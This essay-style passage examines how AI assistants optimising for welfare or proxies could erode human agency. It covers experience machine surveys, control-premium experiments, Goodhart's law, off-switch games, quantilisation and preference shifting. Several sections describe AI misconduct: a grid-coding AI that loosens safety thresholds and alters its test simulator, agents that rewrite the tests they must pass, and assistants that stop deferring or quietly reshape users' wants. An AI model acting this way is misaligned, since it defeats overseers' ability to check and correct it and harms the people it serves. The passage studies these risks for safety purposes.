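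Suppose Ruth chooses whichever job is at the top of her list of vacancies, the school or the hospital. An assistant that wants to satisfy her preferences might ask which she would choose if the order didn't influence her, but there may be no answer. She likes the jobs for different reasons, and which reasons seem weightier depends on what she thinks about first. More information or better logic wouldn't necessarily change that. Infante and colleagues deny that correct reasoning has to produce preferences that are independent of context. If it doesn't, the assistant has no hidden preference to discover, and if it said that Ruth "really" wants to work at the hospital, it would be making the choice for her.

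Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether her attitudes fit together. Beck thinks purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't have to assume that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside anyone, which makes the idea less mysterious. But if Ruth's attitudes conflict, there is usually more than one way to make them consistent, and someone still has to decide which attitude to drop.

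The objection is therefore much stronger for careers than for anti-freeze. The man with the bottle has a settled wish to stay alive, and one false belief is stopping him from acting on it. Sugden instead proposes that economists try to give people opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without first deciding what that is. A hedonist can ignore the dispute, because an assistant that maximises pleasure does not need to know what Ruth prefers.

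### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine would give a person whatever experiences she wanted for the rest of her life. He designed it to refute mental state theories of welfare. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he tries to remove her practical reasons for staying out. If she runs out of ideas for her program, she can consult a library of suggestions taken from biographies, and she can add a random element so that life still surprises her. "Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" run the machines for everyone, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

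Most readers still would not plug in. They ought to if only experiences mattered, so philosophers long treated the example as a decisive objection to hedonism. Readers' refusal is taken to show that most people care about reality in itself, and the best explanation for that is supposed to be that reality is good for them. This reasoning fails if something else explains their answers better. Readers might doubt that the machine will work or worry about abandoning their children, even though Nozick asks them to set these concerns aside. They might also have status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

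Several surveys have tested these explanations. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports the answers of first-year students in New Zealand to Nozick's question. In an earlier experiment, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and to say whether they would like to leave. He told some of them nothing about the life outside, and told others that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

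Weijers then tried to remove the bias in both directions. His students advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine much more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland kept Boris but made both lives equally happy. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant feelings without changing what they perceive. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers returned to a version close to Nozick's and then added that the person's family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

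| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, at most 24 students per version | Stay in, life outside unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, wealth in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers, 77 students | Boris enters, and will enjoy it more | 55% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | Boris enters, and will be equally happy | 10% |
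| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 people online | Enter, leaving family outside | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people online | Enter, after family have entered theirs | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. When he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had experienced, the share who would stay rose to 59 per cent. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours this explanation, known as status quo bias, and adds risk aversion to it. But with 24 students in a group, one person changes the result by 4 percentage points, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is not meaningful. Writers sometimes report that only 13 per cent of De Brigard's students chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version. Rowland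 points out that reversing the question also reverses the bias, which then favours the machine.

Weijers's steps give a better idea of how much status quo bias explains. The shares for Nozick's machine and for Boris differ by about 40 points. Changing the scenario to reduce worries such as a malfunction accounted for roughly 16 of them. Asking about a stranger rather than oneself added about 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality added another 12. The last step was aimed at status quo bias, and the choice of a stranger was partly aimed at it too, so the bias probably explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* found evidence that philosophers aren't immune to such distortions either. In that study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, against 39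 per cent of other people.

Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who refuse to leave a familiar life are holding on to particular things they value, such as friends and places. Weijers's later results support this, since only 32 per cent of respondents wanted to remain in reality once everyone they loved had gone. Wanting to stay near one's family is not irrational just because it also favours the status quo.

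Rowland's result is the most awkward for hedonists. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people told Boris to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the study for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. This is fair, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Together with Weijers's 55 per cent, this suggests that many people think reality is good for them and that enough pleasure can outweigh it.

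None of the surveys quite matches Ruth's case. Someone who enters the machine loses contact with the world, her real relationships and her influence over events all at once, whereas Ruth's patients and colleagues are still real if an assistant steers her career. One change of wording comes closer. In 2011, Weijers's description said that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60 per cent of 124 students told a stranger like Boris to enter. The later version said that it only *felt* as if they made such decisions, and the figure was 55 per cent. The two versions went to different students in different years, so a gap that small could easily be chance. One would expect a larger gap if real decisions mattered enormously to these students.

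De Brigard's reversal also suggests that asking people whether they want to live under a benevolent optimiser, even after they have done so, wouldn't give good evidence about which life is better. If people grow attached to whatever life they have, those who already live under an optimiser will probably say they want to continue, and those who never have will probably say they don't want to start.

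### What people pay for control

People give up nothing when they answer surveys about imaginary machines. Economists have tried to measure the value of control by letting people pay for it. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Someone may bet on herself only because she overrates her ability, so the experimenters first asked participants to estimate the chance that each question would be answered correctly, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates. The later bets paid $20 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

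Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of answering her question and her partner has a 55 per cent chance of answering his. A bet on herself is worth $10 and a bet on him $11. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up a dollar, or about 9 per cent of what she could have expected to earn. Given their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets.

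Participants varied widely around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) report that the most common premium was zero. Somewhat more than a quarter of participants would pay to depend on themselves, and some would pay to depend on their partner. The premium hardly fell when participants learned more about their partner, so a dislike of uncertainty about the partner does not fully explain it. The study may have underestimated the premium, because participants saw their own probability estimates as they chose, which made it embarrassing to give up money. In a version without the estimates, participants bet on themselves more often.

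This experiment is weak evidence about delegating decisions, because the partner only answers a quiz question and decides nothing for the participant. The premium might reflect a wish to earn money by one's own performance. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested delegation more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Their participants could choose a project themselves or delegate the choice to another person, and stated the minimum effort they would require from that person in order to delegate. At that minimum, the two options should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a lottery with known chances and prizes, so the experimenters later asked the same people how much money they would accept in place of each lottery, with no one else involved. People valued the lottery from delegating about 17 per cent more highly than the one from keeping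 control, so they had in effect given up that much to make the decision themselves.

But the delegate in this experiment had interests of his own, as human delegates usually do. Participants might have disliked depending on someone who wanted something different, and might have felt differently about a helper who wanted only what was good for them. Both experiments also measured what people would give up to control single decisions with small stakes. Someone who would sell one evening for $50 might not sell all her evenings at that rate, because the last few would be worth far more to her. So the results don't show that people would accept a fully managed life in return for 20 per cent more welfare.

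*Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's wish to determine their own results, cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people refused to rely on algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. How much they could change it mattered surprisingly little. This might reassure a designer, because people who keep a small say will accept a great deal of help. It also suggests that an assistant could easily satisfy people's wish for control without leaving them much of it.

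Hedonists can explain all these results by saying that control is pleasant and that people accept losses for that pleasure. Conly could say that some of them are losing out by mistake. Owens and colleagues note that money lost through overconfidence is plainly a loss of welfare, but money given up for the sake of control may not be. If Ruth knowingly accepts a slightly worse career so that she can choose it herself, an assistant that "corrects" her has misunderstood what she wanted.

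### When nothing needs doing

When people give up money to choose for themselves, they gain influence over a result that they could have spoiled. If machines could do everything better, people might have little of importance left to influence. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers this prospect and distinguishes the loss of paid work, which would leave people free to pursue their hobbies, from a deeper redundancy in which most other effort would lose its purpose too. People exercise partly to be healthy, but a drug might do that better. They browse in shops to find things they like, but a system that knew their tastes could choose for them. A machine might even do some of the work of bringing up a child better than a parent.

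Bostrom thinks that a good life could survive this. People could still feel great pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club. A machine that dropped it in would not help her, because the goal she has chosen includes how the ball gets there. Other people can supply purposes as well. If Ruth's daughter wants a birthday cake that her mother made, Ruth has to bake it herself, even if a machine could bake a better one.

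These goals depend on how a result comes about, so an optimiser cannot achieve them on a person's behalf. They give people back some real influence, since a golfer who practises does get better scores, provided that nobody secretly adjusts the wind. They don't restore the chance to prevent a serious harm that would otherwise have happened. Ruth's campaign to save the rural hospital mattered to her because patients needed the hospital, and a game in which an assistant had agreed to let her rescue it could not matter to her in that way. Whether people would miss this depends on how much of their sense of purpose comes from being needed. Someone who spends her evenings caring for a sick parent might be glad if she were no longer needed.

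### Rules for present assistants

Companies that build AI assistants already have to decide how far to put welfare first. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. OpenAI has a similar policy in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. An assistant may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. Both companies make exceptions for cases such as suicide risk.

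On smoking, both companies are closer to Mill than to Conly. Their assistants may warn a smoker but should not trick him into stopping. This position is easier to justify while assistants often misjudge people, and it would be a stronger commitment to autonomy if the companies kept it after assistants' judgment improved.

The rules are less clear when the user has made no decision for the assistant to respect. Anthropic accepts that users may rely on Claude when they would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If Ruth asks for help with a job application, Claude has to judge whether she would, on reflection, rather have practised writing it herself. The answer is easy if she has said so. If she hasn't, Claude has to supply the preference itself, and Infante and colleagues doubt that such preferences always exist.

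## What strong optimisation does to a value that is left out or badly measured

An assistant that has to guess what Ruth would want on reflection will sometimes guess wrong, and it may completely overlook something she cares about. People who help one another make the same mistakes, but their limited power usually limits the harm. Some researchers fear that a much more capable helper would turn a small omission into a disaster.

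The best-known statement of this fear is Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find one very good experience and replay it forever. Another might want the right feelings without caring whether they matched reality. It would become its own experience machine, feeling that it had made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it had done none of these things. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

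Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis is that strongly optimising a utility function that lacks one part of human value can destroy most or all of the value of the result. He doesn't think every omission would do this, only that more than one would.

Agency is one of the parts a designer could leave out. Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky lists what he would want in a future civilisation, including "freely choosing" alongside enjoyment, variety, learning and discovery. Suppose a designer included everything on the list except free choice. An optimiser might then arrange varied and happy lives for people, with real friends and real discoveries. Such a future is less obviously worthless than the one in the boredom case, and might only be worse than it could have been.

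Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily develop something like human boredom, even though an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. An agent that wanted only paperclips would at first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make them. It would search less as it found fewer improvements, and would end up repeating the best method it had found. Humans want novelty even when it has stopped being useful. One commenter doubted that most humans do, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. The commenter may be right about humans, but that doesn't make a paperclip maker any more likely to develop boredom.

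This objection helps even less with agency. An optimiser might well seek options and control for itself, because they are useful for almost any goal, but this does not imply that it would seek them for Ruth.

### Goodhart's law

Designers often leave something out because they can't measure it. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the examples of schools that track test scores because education is hard to measure, and governments that track GDP in place of welfare. Test scores and GDP are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people really value.

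According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart's law began as Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave it the general form most people know, that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it.

Suppose Ruth fills in a weekly survey about how satisfied she is. While nobody is trying to raise her answers, they are a fair guide to how her life is going. An assistant with the task of raising them might improve her life, but it might also discover that she gives higher marks on Friday afternoons and send the survey then. Counting the decisions she makes each week would be no better as a measure of her agency, because the assistant could ask her to approve every email. (More sophisticated measures of people's power have flaws of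 their own.)

### Comfort and choice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better for her. Because resources are limited, beyond some point she can gain more of one only by giving up some of another. A robot receives a utility function that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to maximise that function.

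"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the state of the world eventually stops changing, every attribute the robot's utility function leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by converting a little of it into something the function counts, so the world would still be changing.

To see what this does to a person's welfare, suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between Ruth's comfort, c, and her room to choose, a. She starts with 20 units of each, and 60 are unused. The assistant raises only c. It first spends the unused 60 units, which costs her nothing. Then it starts converting her room to choose into comfort, perhaps by taking over decisions that cause her stress. The result depends on how the two goods combine to make her life go well. Here are two possibilities:

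V₁ = √c + √a

V₂ = √(c × a)

| | Comfort | Choice | V₁ (sum of roots) | V₂ (root of product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 8.9 | 20 |
| After using the spare units | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 40 |
| After converting all choice | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |

Under both formulas, the assistant helps Ruth a lot at first and then harms her. Someone who checked on her only during the first stage would think the assistant was working perfectly. Under the first formula she still ends up slightly better off than she began, but under the second she loses everything.

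V₁ and V₂ differ in whether comfort can replace choice. In V₁ each good contributes separately, so enough comfort makes up for having no choice at all, whereas in V₂ comfort is worth nothing to someone with no choice. Yudkowsky's examples fit V₂, since he thinks no amount of pleasure makes up for endless repetition. Mill called individuality one of the elements of well-being, which is closer to V₁. A hedonist would say that a matters only through its effect on c, and that the assistant has done nothing wrong. So the fragility of value is partly an ethical claim, and no theorem about optimisation can establish it alone.

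The result also depends on the starting point. If Ruth had begun with 30 units of each good, V₁ would have fallen from 11 at the start to 10 at the end, so complete optimisation would have left her worse off even on the more forgiving formula. People who already have plenty of choice have more to lose from an optimiser that ignores it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimisation lowers the person's utility below any given level. If the world is changed far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or worse than any given standard, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall low enough. They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell it to raise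 only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

Neth argues that these conditions are too weak, because they don't guarantee any harm if the omitted attribute has a floor that is not very low. Such a floor protects Ruth under the first formula, since her room to choose cannot fall below zero. Neth also argues that the conditions are too strong, because they exclude any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though the same kind of failure can occur with such functions. For example, V₂ never falls below zero, but the assistant still drives it to zero.

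Neth's replacement is a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds if people now have some of an omitted good and any possible world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one. When it holds, completely optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they are today. Ruth's situation meets the condition on V₂ but not on V₁. The condition doesn't determine how soon the harm arrives, and Neth accepts that pursuing a proxy can improve things for a while.

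### How large the mistake has to be

Leaving agency out entirely is a large mistake, but including it with a slightly wrong weight might not be enough to protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this using proxies that count everything people care about but trade the parts off at the wrong rate. In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some ways of weighing the two, the AI's best plan is to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

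The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose the assistant maximises 51c + 49a, which counts choice almost as much as comfort. Each unit it moves from choice to comfort raises the score by 2, so it moves all of them, and Ruth ends up with no choice. An assistant that maximised c^0.9 × a^0.1 would weigh the goods much more unequally, yet it would stop at 90 units of comfort and 10 of choice. That is worth 30 on V₂, well below the best possible 50 but above the 20 she started with. Here, knowing that Ruth needs some of each good matters more than knowing exactly how much she values them.

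Cross and colleagues also consider training an AI to agree with people about nearly every possible state of the world. They describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People most want both to go straight, and if both turn they crash. An AI could agree with people about three of the four outcomes and still give the crash the highest score. With 20 sets of points there are more than a million outcomes, so an AI could pass a test that allowed one error in a million and still aim for the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, however strict a test of this kind is, some disastrous scoring function will pass it, because the function's only error can be a narrow spike in the score around the worst possible state.

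These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spike unnatural. Small errors also do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose an assistant's estimate of Ruth's welfare is off by at most 5 points for every life she could lead. If her best possible life is worth 90, the assistant scores it at 85 or more. It will therefore choose a life with a score of at least 85, which must be worth at least 80. Ruth loses at most 10 points, however powerful the assistant is.

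The danger comes from an assistant that is right about familiar lives but badly wrong about some unfamiliar one, because a strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, and that may be the life it has misjudged. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a very high score still indicates real value if very large errors are much rarer than very large amounts of real value. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

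Small errors can also accumulate over time. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal that earns a large reward, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns almost nothing. If the designer gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent earns the most on average by staying there for ever. An assistant that slightly valued Ruth's savings for their own sake might similarly keep putting off the year abroad she was saving for.

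Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much designers would have to tell a very capable AI to make a fixed goal safe. Their lower bound on the number of bits of information is

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome. V is the lowest acceptable value, and v is roughly the value people could expect from an agent that maximised an arbitrary goal. D measures, in bits, how far V lies above v. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 million bits, less than the text of a typical novel. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are much worse. For an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designers might need to cover millions or billions of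 outcomes.

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the number would often remain huge. But people generalise much more widely. Anyone who learns that Ruth hates night shifts can rule out many different kinds of job. So the result is more useful as a warning about fixed goals than as an estimate of how much an AI would need to know.

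Their main illustration is an AI that writes code for an electricity grid and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An AI that acted at random would be harmless because it could hardly ever get a code change accepted. They compare the altered simulator to recent reports of AI agents that changed the tests they were supposed to pass.

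Neth cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023), who found a rise and fall like the one in the comfort example when they trained language models against a simplified model of what people like. They measured the quality of answers, so their results support the general pattern but give no evidence about what would happen to people's agency.

### Whether anyone's values are safe to maximise

Most discussions of fragility compare human values with those of an AI. Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that the argument does not depend on why the values differ. If strongly optimising for slightly wrong values produces a worthless outcome, the same should be true when those values belong to another human.

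Yudkowsky's examples include endless repetition of the best experience and bliss in an experience machine. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures, but by Yudkowsky's standards a future built to their taste would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree about most ordinary decisions. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

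Even two people who want almost the same things could disagree this badly. Suppose Ruth's sister maximised 51c + 49a and Ruth maximised 49c + 51a. They would act almost identically in daily life, but with complete control over the 100 units, her sister would eliminate choice and Ruth would eliminate comfort.

A defender of human optimisers could reply that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also takes the reasoning to the absurd conclusion that a person should not trust even her future self with the universe, because her values change when she reads a book or falls in love. He rejects this conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maker. He also reports Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific mistakes, such as removing boredom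 altogether rather than getting it slightly wrong.

Carlsmith argues that people have never shared a single utility function, and have lived together partly because checks and balances stopped anyone from imposing theirs on everyone else. If giving any one optimiser control of the universe would be dangerous, it would still be dangerous if the optimiser had some human's values instead of an AI's. One commenter on the essay noted that population growth constantly adds people with different values, yet few would prefer a world with a tenth as many people. Differences in values seem to matter much less when nobody has unlimited power to act on theirs.

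Spreading power around is not enough to protect what people care about. Carlsmith warns that a world of competing AIs, each devoted to a different item of office stationery, might be no better for people than a single AI devoted to paperclips. People would need enough of the power themselves.

### Agency as a way of correcting mistakes

Agency is a value that an optimiser might destroy, and it is also what allows people to notice that the optimiser is going wrong and to stop it.

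In a second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the state of the world at regular intervals and can switch the robot off or give it a new goal. This achieves nothing if the robot may destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its score, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, and the person always tells it to pursue the goods that matter most to her at that moment, her utility keeps rising as long as the robot doesn't change the world too much between checks. If the robot can also hold every other good constant while it works, and each new goal contains the most and the least important goods, the process leads to the best possible result.

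In the example, Ruth would step in when she had 80 units of comfort and 20 of choice. Under V₁, another unit of choice is then worth about twice as much to her as another unit of comfort. She tells the assistant to give her more choice and stops it when she has 50 units of each, without having to write down her utility function.

Neth objects that this method requires people to know how much each good matters at every point, and that they use proxies because they don't know this. His proposal, "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They let the AI pursue its proxy until things get worse, then switch it off and look for a better proxy. Things could get worse straight away, so this doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it prevents a long decline. It also assumes that the AI will let people switch it off.

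That assumption makes agency different from other values a designer might forget. If the assistant neglected music, Ruth would notice and could tell it so. But if it neglects her room to choose, it gradually removes her means of objecting. It may stop telling her about vacancies, so that she has nothing to compare her job with, or let her forget how to manage without its help. By the time she has 100 units of comfort and none of choice, she can no longer ask for a different division.

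This gives even a hedonist a reason to protect people's agency. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might still doubt that an assistant's measure of pleasure is exactly right, and would want people to be able to say when it is wrong. Conly could likewise want people to be able to say when a law that forces them to be healthy is mistaken.

But correcting mistakes requires less agency than many people want. A committee that could inspect every assistant and switch it off might catch most errors while Ruth decided nothing about her own career. The argument also depends on there being errors to correct. If everyone knew that the assistant's utility function was perfect, the only reason left to let Ruth decide would be that agency is valuable in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a related distinction between whether an AI always responds to human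 intervention and whether it brings benefits, since it may do either without the other.

### An assistant that asks

An assistant could also allow for its own possible mistakes. Researchers study this idea with assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes these as games in which a human and a robot share one utility function that only the human knows. The robot aims only to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn from the human's behaviour.

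In the simplest version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. A human who makes no mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so for any beliefs the robot may have about U,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the robot expects if it lets the human decide, and the right side is the best it can expect from deciding alone. It never expects to do worse by asking, and it expects to do better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good.

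Suppose a research post comes up, and Ruth's assistant can accept it for her, decline it or ask her. The post is worth 40 to her if it suits her and −30 if it doesn't.

| Chance that the post suits her | Accept without asking | Ask her | Ask her, if she misjudges 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 24 | 22.2 |
| 99% | 39.3 | 39.6 | 37.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 38 |

At 60 per cent, asking is worth far more than accepting. For the same reason, the assistant should keep her options open and avoid offending the village school while she might still want to work there.

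As the assistant learns, the benefit of asking shrinks. At 99 per cent it is only 0.3, and the trouble of interrupting her might outweigh that. If she sometimes misjudges what suits her, the assistant does better by not asking. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* says more generally that a robot which already knows the human's utility never does better by waiting for a fallible human than by choosing for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

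In this kind of game, the assistant consults Ruth because she has information it needs. Once it has that information, it has no further reason to ask her. A designer could give it a lasting reason by adding value for her having decided. Adding 10 points for this would make asking score highest in every row of the table. But this puts agency directly into the utility function, and the designer would then face the difficulties of getting its weight right.

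The assistant might also become confident too soon. If none of the utility functions it considers includes agency, ten years of watching Ruth will only teach it which of those functions fits her best. It will grow more certain while still being wrong, and will stop asking. And if Infante and colleagues are correct that people sometimes have no settled preference to discover, the assistant may mistake a passing mood for one.

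### Optimising less hard

A designer who can't remove the errors from a goal could have the AI pursue it less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However little an AI knows about what people want, some combination of goal and level of optimisation gives better results than acting with no information. The proof doesn't show how to find that level. AI companies already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its earlier behaviour during later training, or by stopping that training early.

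In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact method called quantilisation, which Cross and colleagues suggest as a possible way forward. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to actions and which designers consider reasonably safe, such as the plans an ordinary careers adviser might suggest. It ranks these actions by its utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10 per cent, it picks from the best tenth of the adviser's plans. A maximiser would search every possible plan and take the one with the highest score.

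The method limits harm even when the utility function leaves something out. Restricting the choice to the top tenth can make any given plan at most ten times as likely as it was before. So for any kind of harm, whether or not anyone thought to measure it,

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

If one in a thousand of the adviser's plans would badly damage Ruth's ability to run her own life, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most one time in a hundred, without anyone having to define agency.

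However, a quantilising assistant does only as well, on average, as the top tenth of an adviser's plans, and it will never find a brilliant plan that no adviser would suggest. Making q smaller improves the results but weakens the guarantee. With q at one in a thousand, the assistant could choose a harmful plan every time without breaking the bound. Risks also add up over repeated decisions. If each of a hundred independent choices has a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, there is a 63 per cent chance of serious harm at least once.

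The guarantee depends on how good the base distribution is. If the adviser usually leaves the final decision to the client, most of the quantiliser's plans will probably do so too. If advisers routinely make decisions for people like Ruth, the quantiliser will too, and when taking over raises its score, it may do so more often than they do.

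## Whether serving people's wants changes the wants, and what studies of AI assistants show

A quantilising assistant imitates careers advisers, who often change what their clients want. A persuasive adviser might talk Ruth into trying management, and after a few years she might want nothing else. Most of the dangers of strong optimisation described so far come from an assistant being wrong about what Ruth wants. But an assistant's help could also cause a preference shift, meaning that serving her wants changes them. The assistant could then satisfy her completely even though it had chosen her wants for her.

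Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this makes AI dangerous even when it does what its users intend, which is what many researchers aim for. They think such an "intent-aligned" AI would gradually reduce people's control over their lives even if it never lied, never sought power and understood its users perfectly, because AI will shape what people intend, as family, culture and politics already do. They think most safety research treats intentions as if nothing could influence them. An AI whose task is to win approval can solve people's problems or get them to want simpler things, and Mitelut and colleagues expect the second to be easier. They imagine an AI looking after a mouse in a small grid that contains plain food, better food, company, danger and an unexplored square. The AI removes the danger, and then other squares too,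 until the mouse has little more than it needs to survive.

People might not notice this happening to them. Their sense of agency is an unreliable warning, since it can arise merely because an event matched their prediction. Meeting their basic psychological needs doesn't offer much protection either. According to a well-known theory of motivation, these are the needs to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Mitelut and colleagues point out that slaves could feel all of these if they had a few tasks to choose from, did them well and were close to other slaves.

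Their argument about prediction is weaker. They suggest that an AI able to predict a person's choices with, say, more than 30 per cent accuracy would pre-empt her agency. Ruth's friends can probably predict hers that well already, and a correct forecast in a sealed envelope doesn't make her choices any less effective. Their claim that wants are easier to change than to satisfy also comes with little evidence. It must depend on the want, and they accept that hunger, for example, is very hard to change. They expect an AI to put most pressure on the wants that are easiest to change, which they think are often social ones.

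### A separate penalty for lost options

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should calculate how each action affects a person's future options, separately from how well it serves her present intention. They define her agency at time t as the total value of the goals open to her:

F(t) = Σ f(gᵢ, t)

Here gᵢ is a goal, and f combines how much good the goal would do her with how able she is to achieve it. The AI then picks the action a with the highest value of

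A(a) + K(a), where K(a) = Σ Uᵢ(a) × f(gᵢ, t+1)

A(a) is how highly the AI expects a person to rate the action, given her intention. K(a) adds up the value of her goals after the action. The factor Uᵢ is 1 if a goal has kept or gained value, and a penalty factor, ζ, if the goal has lost value. The full version of K also includes the goals of everyone else the action affects.

Suppose Ruth could pursue a career in hospitals, schools or research, worth 10, 6 and 4. An action that raised hospitals to 15 and lowered schools to 3 would increase the simple total from 20 to 22. If ζ is 0.25, schools count for only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 after the action. K is then 19.75, less than the original 20, so on this measure the assistant does better not to act.

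But the penalty disappears when an option is lost completely, because the option's value is then 0, and 0 times ζ is still 0. If the assistant raised hospitals to 18 and made a school career impossible, K would be 22 whatever the penalty. A negative ζ would be even worse, because the assistant would score more for destroying an option than for damaging it. Mitelut and colleagues say that their formula allows for losses of agency that no economic gain could outweigh. To achieve that, they should make the easy change of applying the penalty to the value an option has lost rather than the value it has left.

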